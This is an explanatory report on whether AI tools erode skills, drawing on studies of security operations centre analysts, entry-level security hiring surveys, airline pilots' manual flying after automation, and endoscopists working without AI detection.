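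Analysts could also write their own instructions for the assistant, setting the order of the lookups and when to abandon a line of inquiry. The median overlap between draft and report was 98 per cent with analyst-written instructions, compared with 70 per cent with the original ones. Some of that gap may reflect which analysts wrote instructions and which tickets they chose. Still, these analysts already had an investigative routine to write down, and a newcomer does not yet have one.

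The managers' policy kept a period of manual work at the start of the job. A SOC that gave recruits the assistant on their first day would remove that period, and the study offers no evidence about how this would affect them. The study included no novices and didn't test analysts' unaided performance before or after they used the assistant, so it can't measure missed skill formation or skill loss. Near the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the assistant's name). The remark shows how much the analyst had come to rely on the assistant, but not whether they could still do the work without it.

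Banstola and colleagues wanted to know whether analysts would use such an assistant, adapt it to their work, and benefit from it. Closely observing a few people in one SOC was a sensible way to find out, and a controlled experiment was not feasible there. The study was not intended to measure learning.

### Asking for an explanation

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied a simpler arrangement at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 of its analysts sent 3,090 usable queries through a chat window to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. About 31 per cent of the queries were about computer commands, typically what a command found in the logs would do. In another 22 per cent, analysts asked for help with writing, such as improving an incident description, and 11 per cent were about scripts and other code. Analysts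 asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted help understanding the evidence but preferred to make the decision themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 SOC staff, supports this. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected using them for core decisions such as detecting attacks.

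The 4 per cent may reflect the tool's limits as much as the analysts' preferences, however. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential information. It therefore lacked most of the evidence, and analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next, which gave analysts something close to a verdict without their asking for one. The assistant at the university had access to much more information, and it included a verdict in every draft.

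Nearly all the eSentire analysts had three to five years' experience, and only three were interns or students on work placements. Use was very uneven, with one person sending about 600 of the queries. The study did not measure whether anyone became faster or more accurate.

The study does suggest how a chat assistant might help people learn. An analyst who asks what an unfamiliar command does gets an explanation while the case is still fresh, and some of the longer conversations were clearly attempts to learn a subject, such as how authentication works. Analysts should ask about the same command less often over time if they remember the answers, but not if they rely on the assistant instead. In its *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian national research agency whose staff led the work, announces a follow-up that will cover two years of data and examine the analysts' experiences.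 Two years of data might be enough to show whether analysts are remembering the answers.

### When repetition holds people back

Other research on SOCs challenges the idea that juniors lose something valuable when software takes over their routine work. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. The title comes from one interviewee's remark, not a measurement, that 99 per cent of alarms were false but staff still had to look at them. Most of those alarms were probably correct detections of harmless activity. Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking them as tedious work that can wear analysts out until they stop reacting to alarms. They cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target, where one security team passed on an alarm about the malware and a second team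 ignored it.

The same interviews show analysts learning from false alarms. One firm's customer sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so each sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after being misled by a network that went quiet every Friday. In the survey, 17 of the 20 respondents agreed that knowing the state of the network helped them decide whether an alert was accurate, and nobody disagreed. But once an analyst knows about the furniture, more alarms from its sales teach them nothing new.

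Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* that repetition actively prevents growth. They observed a company's SOC for six months, developed a model of why its analysts burned out, and found that it also fitted field notes from a university SOC. Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) present the same model in *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, after four years of fieldwork at five SOCs.

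According to the model, managers don't trust analysts with few skills, so they withhold access to sensitive systems and expect them to follow procedures exactly. Those analysts never get to handle an unfamiliar incident in their own way, so they gain no new skills, and managers continue to withhold access. Managers also have to justify the SOC's budget, which encourages them to count closed tickets. Eventually analysts feel they are achieving nothing and burn out. The cycle can reverse if a manager gives analysts a little more freedom, because they then learn from new kinds of incidents and earn more trust.

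One fieldworker burned out within weeks. He was matching entries from different logs by hand, spending about ten minutes on each of at least 15 incidents a day. The researchers then built a tool that found the same information in ten seconds, and they report that analysts gained time for more sophisticated work. In response, the SOC's manager also gave malware incidents to a compliance specialist, who had little technical background and felt out of his depth. After the researchers simplified the tool, he could do the work, which they count as growth in his skills.

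This evidence covers boredom, morale and how managers assign work, but it doesn't measure whether analysts became better at detecting attacks. The researchers were also judging a tool they had built. The evidence isn't fully independent of the more recent university study, because Xinming Ou co-wrote both, as well as the 2015 paper. Repetition was only part of the problem. Analysts who wanted to investigate further often lacked access or had to keep up their ticket counts, and software that finds information faster doesn't solve either problem.

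If repetition builds expertise, analysts should keep improving as they handle more alerts of the same kind. If it holds them back, they should stop improving early, and further progress should depend on new kinds of incident and the freedom to pursue them. Nobody has tested this directly, but the evidence fits a mixture of both. Sundaramurthy and colleagues accept that fixed procedures guide newcomers and become restrictive only as analysts gain experience. The university's managers trusted students to check the assistant after perhaps a few hundred hours. The first weeks of triage may therefore be worth keeping, but a second year of the same alerts might teach little.

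A SOC could test whether handling more tunnel alerts makes analysts better at spotting intrusions by mixing a few simulated intrusions into a set of ordinary tunnel alerts and having analysts with different amounts of experience review them without the assistant. If analysts who have closed 500 tunnel alerts find no more of the intrusions than those who have closed 50, the extra 450 did not make them better at spotting this kind of attack. If they find fewer, they may have stopped looking for attacks after closing so many similar alerts.

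The 2017 tool and the 2026 assistant both take over gathering the facts of an incident. The earlier tool left the analysis to the analyst, but the assistant also proposes a verdict, which leaves less for a junior to do. Singh and colleagues recommend showing analysts only the evidence by default, so that they continue to make the decision themselves.

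## Entry-level security jobs and what staff report

The analysts at eSentire and at the university already had their jobs when they began working with AI. A beginner in 2026 must first find a job, and those who can't get no practice on real alerts, with or without AI. The figures on whether juniors are losing posts conflict, partly because some are counts of adverts, some of employers and some of people.

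### Senior and junior job titles

In August 2026 the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, published an analysis of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7. It compared October 2025 to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier. According to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), adverts with a senior job title rose by 65 per cent, those with a junior title by 5.9 per cent, and the total by 9.5 per cent. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*, wrote that senior adverts grew by 65 per cent "between October 2025 and March 2026", which sounds as if the whole rise took place within those six months.

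The gap between 65 and 5.9 looks like employers turning away from juniors. But only 6.7 per cent of the adverts had a senior title and 0.7 per cent a junior one. For every 10,000 adverts in the latest half-year, the percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Job title | A year earlier | Latest half-year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 406 | 670 | +65% |
| Junior | 66 | 70 | +5.9% |
| Neither | 8,660 | 9,260 | +7% |
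| All adverts | 9,132 | 10,000 | +9.5% |

Adverts with junior titles did almost as well as those that named no level, which were the great majority. Junior adverts also did slightly better than in the previous half-year, when they fell by 0.6 per cent. Only senior titles stood out, and their rise could mean either that employers were recruiting more experienced people or that they were giving existing jobs more senior titles.

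The analysts sorted adverts by title because only some adverts state the years of experience required, though they accept that titles are partly marketing. Adverts for SOC analysts, a common first job, made up 12 per cent of the total, about 17 times the share for all junior titles combined, so most posts open to beginners are probably in the group with neither title. Tracking the years of experience employers want from SOC analysts would better show whether beginners are being shut out.

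Employers do seem to be asking for AI skills more often. The share of adverts requiring them doubled in a year, from 14.2 to 28.5 per cent. D3 Security, a software vendor, examined 665 adverts for its *SOC Rebuild Index 2026* (2026) and found that 22.7 per cent asked for AI or automation skills. Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets to name up to three competencies that were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. Hands-on experience with AI agents came first at 49 per cent, with technical depth at 48 and human skills at 45. Several of the companies behind these figures sell AI tools or training, so they benefit if employers and graduates believe such skills are scarce.

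Job adverts also contain little information about what a recruit will learn. Of two companies advertising for a junior analyst, one may have the recruit investigate alerts while the other has them approve an agent's verdicts all day.

### Employers that report cuts

Barracuda, a security software company, surveyed 2,000 mid- and senior-level IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries, at organisations with 100 to 2,000 employees. On jobs, the survey asked, "Has your security head count been impacted at all by AI?" (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*). According to Barracuda's own summary (Mushegian, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap*), AI was already affecting roles or head count at 79 per cent of the organisations, and 56 per cent had made reductions linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and more senior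 positions.

The Australian results attracted more attention. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI cuts entry-level cyber jobs in Australian firms*, reports that 45 per cent of Australian organisations had replaced or eliminated entry-level roles because of AI, compared with 33 per cent for more senior roles. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) based its headline on the first figure. Barracuda's survey had 200 Australian respondents, so the two percentages represent about 90 and 66 organisations. The gap could be real, but in a survey of 16 countries, one or two may show a gap that large by chance. The even split worldwide is better evidence, and it doesn't suggest that most of the cuts are to junior roles.

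The percentages also count organisations, not jobs. A company that leaves one junior vacancy unfilled can give the same answer as a company that dismisses eight analysts, so readers cannot tell from the 45 per cent how many posts have gone. Respondents had to judge whether AI was the cause, and a manager may prefer to credit AI for a cut that the budget would have forced anyway. The same problem affects a survey by Exabeam, another security software company. ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* reports that 37 per cent of Exabeam's respondents had let security staff go and said that AI automation had reduced the need for them.

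### How the SANS figures compare

SANS Institute sells security training, so it has a different commercial interest from the software vendors. Its annual workforce report (SANS Institute, 2026) drew on almost 1,000 practitioners, leaders and human-resources staff in six regions. According to the report, 74 per cent of teams were changing their size or roles because of AI. Where roles were changing, SOC and security analysts had the most reductions, followed by threat intelligence analysts and incident responders. Two SANS leaders told a conference that AI was mostly reducing entry-level jobs, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026).

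SANS reports a worse outlook for juniors on this point than Barracuda's worldwide figures show. But SANS counts SOC analysts as entry-level, and many of them have years of experience, as do most SOC analysts at eSentire.

Another SANS survey gives some reason to doubt that AI has already replaced most juniors. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) covers 444 analysts, administrators and managers, with separate questions for 69 executives. It found that 79 per cent of SOCs used AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that staffing was still the biggest challenge. But a SOC can struggle to find experienced staff while cutting junior posts, so this doesn't rule out the junior job losses that other surveys report.

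Security leaders and practitioners also give different answers. According to the SANS Institute, 59 per cent of leaders say that management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, but only 32 per cent of practitioners agree. Barracuda surveyed only decision-makers, who know more about the budget but may know less about how the work has changed.

Broader surveys of technology employers also conflict. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, reports that AI is creating jobs, including entry-level ones, at the organisations it surveyed. But its *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026) puts the net effect on hiring for entry-level technical positions in Europe at minus 3 per cent, and warns of a later shortage of mid-level and senior staff. In the same report, 48 per cent of organisations were understaffed in cybersecurity.

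### Young workers across the economy

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with employment in less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the others. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. A revised version in November 2025 put the relative decline at 16 per cent.

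In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger used CVs and job adverts covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to bring generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more.

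The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced junior hiring even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. A general hiring freeze affects both groups, so it cannot explain a gap between them. They also found the pattern when they excluded technology companies.

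These checks make it unlikely that interest rates and over-hiring explain everything, but they don't rule it out. A company facing higher borrowing costs might cancel its software projects first, which would hurt young programmers more than other young staff. The comparison between firms has a similar weakness, because the firms that recruited AI specialists may also have hired too many people in 2021.

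Neither study measures security jobs separately, and both cover a period before the agents of 2026. But they suggest how security teams could lose their junior staff without anyone noticing. If a SOC has six junior analysts, two move up or leave each year, and it stops replacing them, it will have none after three years without dismissing anyone. A survey of the remaining staff in the first year might find only that they liked their new tools.

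### What staff say about their skills

In August and September 2026, Swimlane, which sells AI agents for SOCs, surveyed 500 security staff and managers in the US and the UK, all at organisations that already used AI. Kitson (2026), in *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, reports that 62 per cent said AI was helping them develop their security skills, while 24 per cent said it was limiting their ability to do so. Of these two groups, 92 and 91 per cent respectively said AI had improved their job satisfaction.

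Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports that 88 per cent of the whole sample were more satisfied. If everyone who reported neither help nor harm belongs to a third group, only about two-thirds of that group were more satisfied. Satisfaction therefore seems to depend less on whether AI helps people learn than on how much it affects their work. AI may simply have taken over more tedious tasks for the first two groups than for the third.

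The 62 and 24 per cent figures don't measure skill either. Someone who has learned to direct an AI agent can truthfully report new skills while getting worse at investigating an alert without one. Self-reports are especially weak evidence about skills people never developed. Experienced analysts can compare their present ability with what they remember, but recruits who have always worked with AI don't know what they would have learned without it. The sample also included managers, who were consistently more positive than practitioners, and left out everyone who had failed to get a job.

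The vendors acknowledge the concern. Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, told Muncaster that routine work had been one of the ways analysts learned the fundamentals. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of 500 security professionals in a survey it commissioned had seen positive outcomes from AI, but Rapid7 also lists "eroding analyst skills" among the real risks. Many analysts would be glad to lose some routine work, though. Muncaster cites a 2025 report by Abnormal AI, also a security vendor, in which 73 per cent of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their career growth.

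How much practice juniors have lost varies between SOCs. Only about a third of Swimlane's respondents, all of whom worked at organisations using AI, said it had saved them time on reviewing and triaging alerts, so some juniors may still do much of the triage by hand. By contrast, Arctic Wolf, which monitors other firms' networks, says its AI agents resolve 60 per cent of customers' investigations without human involvement. People working alone handle just 2 per cent, according to Information Age. A junior at Arctic Wolf may therefore never see most cases.

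Swimlane's respondents were more worried about newcomers than about themselves. Thirty-seven per cent expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10 per cent expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience, so in total 47 per cent expected entry to the profession to become harder. CyberEdge Group (2026) surveyed 1,200 security professionals in 17 countries, and 80 per cent expected AI to significantly reduce the number of people needed for their current roles. These are forecasts by people who know the work, but they aren't counts of lost jobs.

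### Confidence in catching errors

In Swimlane's survey, 92 per cent of respondents were confident that they could spot an "incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation". Analysts can believe this and be wrong, because they mostly hear about the errors that somebody catches. If an AI agent makes 20 mistakes in a year and an analyst catches five, the analyst will have caught every mistake they know of, unless the others come to light later.

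About half the respondents also said they would trust their own judgement if the AI's recommendation conflicted with the evidence. But they would first have to notice the conflict, which is the hard part. Zorz points out that analysts who rarely check the AI's reasoning get less practice at spotting when it is wrong.

A SOC could measure this ability by planting ten wrong recommendations among 190 correct ones. The share of correct decisions would be misleading, as it is for a queue of mostly harmless alerts, because an analyst who approved all 200 would score 95 per cent. The SOC would have to count the errors each analyst caught and the correct recommendations they rejected. It could also ask analysts beforehand how many errors they expected to catch, then compare their estimates with the results.

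## Airline pilots: manual flying after decades of autopilot

Aviation researchers have run roughly this kind of test on working airline pilots. They put the pilots in a simulator, switch off the automation or give it false readings, and record how well they cope. These pilots all learned to fly by hand before automation took over the routine parts of the job, so the results are mainly evidence about losing skills and only a little about never developing them.

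### What the automation took over

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how several automated systems divide up the work of flying. The flight director calculates and displays the steering needed to stay on the route. The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls. The flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and often recommends a response.

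While the automation works, the pilots mostly supervise. When it fails, they have to read the basic instruments and steer, and also keep track of where they are, decide what comes next and work out which reading is wrong. Bainbridge described this situation in 1983.

Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and colleagues separate the hand-eye skills of scanning instruments and steering from the cognitive skills of navigating and recognising faults. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their cognitive skill. Airline pilots keep flying, though, and they can switch off the autopilot now and then and follow along in their heads while the computer navigates. Casner wanted to know whether that was enough to maintain their skills.

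### Steering, navigating and spotting faults

Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours volunteered to spend about five hours in NASA's simulator. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

The pilots steered fairly well. In 96 hand-flown segments on the way to the airport, they left their assigned course once. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 18 of those segments, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They controlled speed worst when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which keeps a pilot very busy. Casner and colleagues call these skills rusty but largely intact.

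Next the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

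Navigation may have come out worse in the tests partly because the pilots had practised it less. Eleven of them at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay in practice, though only two of those also switched off the flight director. None ever practised navigating with beacons. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of skill fade at different rates, because its pilots had stopped practising both.

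For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. When the altimeter in front of the pilot began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong. Only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling readings like these in their airline's refresher training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

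The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer may lose the skill, but some pilots may also be less attentive both when they supervise and when they fly. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots at the start of their careers, so the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

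### Recent practice and career experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline in a simulator where they had just passed their annual licence check. Each flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine shut down, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 per cent were tolerable but below that standard.

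In the previous month, the pilots had made an average of 25 flights and had hand-flown about three of the approaches, with a range of none to ten. Those who had hand-flown more kept a steadier speed on the approach (a correlation of 0.44). Career hours in older, less automated aircraft had no detectable link with how closely pilots held speed, height or course. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience.

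The statistics support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Across 74 measures of performance, Ebbatson found 12 significant correlations with recent practice and six with career experience. But the published figures imply a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career experience. Under the two-sided test, only about five of the 12 would remain significant. These include the link with speed control, so the main result holds, but career experience also seems to matter, mostly for how smoothly pilots move the controls. Pilots also had some choice about when to fly by hand, and those who were already good at it may have chosen to do it more.

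An airline's route network gets round part of that problem. Long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are longer, whatever they feel about flying by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, which also avoided attracting only confident volunteers. The pilots flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without autopilot or flight director. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

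| Group | Pilots | Mean age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured. Age can't easily explain this, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier. The aircraft might explain it, because the short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots a simulated A340, which is over four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the researchers accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the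 aircraft from that of practice. An airline could separate the two effects by giving some long-haul pilots a few months of short-haul flying and testing them in the A340 simulator before and after.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, many of whom probably also belong to the larger sample. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers drifted so far off the approach path that they would have failed a licence test. These results look worse than those of Casner and colleagues, but a licence test allows less error. A pilot fails it by drifting one dot on the display, while Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The two groups also differed in their most recent simulator sessions, which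 had concentrated on decision-making for the captains and on manual flying for the first officers.

Pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise at it within months, but they don't lose the skill entirely. Their ability to navigate without the computer and make sense of contradictory instrument readings seems to decline more, though the evidence for that comes from smaller studies.

### Air France 447

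Both papers that compared landings per month mention the same accident as an example of inadequate manual flying. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in control while the captain was on a break. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less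 than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA lists wrong control inputs and failures of diagnosis among the causes, which supports the claim that the crew lacked skill but gives much less support to the claim that they had lost it. The copilots had encountered stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for a different Airbus model. Those sessions took place at low altitude, and the pilots knew that the stall warning was coming. Airline pilots didn't fly by hand at cruising altitude. The BEA concluded that training at the time limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic skills, which covers both never learning a skill and losing it, but the details it gives are mostly about things the copilots had never practised.

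The aircraft's displays and warnings were also misleading. The crew received no message that the speed readings had failed. The flight director's bars vanished and reappeared several times, which made them look trustworthy, and they may have directed the pilot to do the wrong thing. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell very low. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. A pilot who learned from that feedback would have learned to pull up when he needed to lower the nose. The BEA, as quoted by FlightGlobal, also attributed his excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock".

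Other pilots might have done little better at first. The BEA found that crews who lost airspeed readings on earlier flights had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, though none of those flights went far off its path. One of the three faults in NASA's simulator was the loss of every airspeed reading, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough during it to set off the stall warning. Half of the 16 set it off no more than twice before they resolved the problem, but the others set it off between four and 13 times.

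French courts have disagreed about who was to blame. In April 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of manslaughter and held them solely responsible. International Business Times UK's *Airbus, Air France Hit With Manslaughter Charges Over Pilot Training Failures* (2026) reports that the court blamed poor pilot training as well as the speed sensors. The legal battle will probably continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). If the verdict stands, it will support the view that the companies failed to teach pilots something they needed, which is different from letting their skills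 fade.

### Rules that require practice

Regulators limit how long pilots can go without flying. Under the American rules that Casner and colleagues described in 2014, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but could go only six months and still fly on instruments. The difference reflects the early finding that cognitive skills fade faster. But these limits were designed for pilots who stop flying. A long-haul pilot in the cockpit every week easily meets them, even if the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

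Recurrent simulator sessions fill some of the gap. The pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had four a year. But the BEA criticised such sessions because they followed a set script, so pilots more or less knew which failure to expect and never had to cope with surprise. Several of its 41 recommendations concerned training and simulators. From March 2019, American rules required airline pilots to train in the simulator for several of the problems that arose on Air France 447, including flying by hand with unreliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall.

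Practice on ordinary flights is harder to arrange. Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation occasionally, but several pilots Ebbatson interviewed called the choice a "catch 22". Switching it off meant more work and they might stray outside the permitted limits, but their skills would fade if they left it on. Ebbatson wanted airlines to discuss in training when manual flying is appropriate, so that practice depended less on each pilot's attitude to risk. Haslbeck and Hoermann proposed giving long-haul pilots some short-haul flights.

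### What security has and lacks

A pilot who fails a check can be stopped from flying passengers, but in most countries anybody can work as a penetration tester or SOC analyst without a licence. Employers often ask for certificates, but an analyst whose unaided performance has declined can usually keep working, and the employer may never find out. No regulator sets a minimum number of alerts that an analyst must investigate by hand each month.

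Security also has simulators, such as the company networks that AISI built to test AI models. An A320 simulator reproduces the cockpit the pilot will use the next day, but an analyst can't learn from a general-purpose practice network that students at one university often set up tunnels. To teach base rates like this one, a simulator would have to copy the employer's network and keep up with changes to it.

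Investigating security alerts is also far less stable than flying an approach to a runway. An approach requires much the same skills from year to year, and the same one-dot limit applies to captains and first officers on long-haul and short-haul flights. Attackers change their methods, and security has no agreed measure of a good investigation. A pilot who drifts off the path sees the needle move within seconds, but an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever.

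Airliners also carry a first officer, who does a large share of the flying. In the Munich study, short-haul first officers made about as many landings as short-haul captains, and long-haul first officers made more than two-thirds as many as long-haul captains. Automation reduced everyone's practice but did not eliminate the junior pilot's job. A SOC can stop hiring juniors, so the effect on newcomers could be much larger than the pilot studies measured. Casner and colleagues warn that their results depend on pilots first mastering the skills by hand, and might not hold if flight schools taught less manual flying.

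Security work involves hardly any hand-eye skill, so the reassuring evidence about pilots' hand-eye skills has little bearing on it. An analyst's work is closer to the pilot's task of tracking what is happening and deciding which reading to believe. An AI agent's wrong verdict is also more like the lagging altimeter than the failure on Air France 447, because it looks just like a correct verdict, whereas an autopilot that disconnects sets off an alarm.

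Security analysts can practise more safely than pilots. A pilot who switches off the autopilot to practise has passengers on board, while an analyst can work through last month's alerts without the AI's verdicts, and any mistakes waste only time.

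## Endoscopists and accountants: performance after the tool was switched off

Endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube, do work that resembles alert triage more than pilots' work does. They watch a long stream of mostly normal images for the few abnormal ones. Some now have an AI tool that points these out, and researchers have tested how well they search without it. The second case is an accounting firm whose staff lost software that had done a whole task for them for seven years.

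### Green boxes and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes an endoscope to the far end of the large bowel, then spends roughly ten minutes slowly pulling it back and inspecting the lining. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and above all for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers.

The AI receives the same video as the doctor. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises the shape and structure of polyps and draws a green box around anything suspicious as it appears on the screen. Many of the boxes surround normal tissue. The doctor decides whether a box contains a polyp and what to do about it.

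Endoscopists miss some polyps that never come into view and others that are visible on the screen. The tool's boxes help only with the second kind. A single colonoscopy misses about 26 per cent of adenomas, according to research cited by Orzeszko and colleagues. The doctor usually doesn't find out about these misses, as with a missed attack in a SOC.

Hospitals can compare doctors without knowing which adenomas each one missed. They use the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If one doctor finds adenomas in 20 of every 100 patients and a colleague with similar patients finds them in 30, the first is probably missing some. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, and guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25 per cent. A SOC could hardly use such a measure on its ordinary alerts,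 because successful attacks are so rare that it would take years to tell a good analyst from a poor one.

### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish endoscopy centres that installed an AI tool in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the tool was on some days and off others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those the same doctors did in the following three months on days when the tool was off. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, when the doctors were getting used to the tool.

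The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

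The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. Any decline in detection therefore seems to have mainly involved less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

### What else changed that winter

The trial randomised AI-on and AI-off days, but the comparison between the months before and after installation was not randomised. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme for the rest of the year. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

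Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later patients included more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. But these patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower it. The researchers adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or as 60 and over. They could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination, because 37 per cent of patients had no reason recorded.

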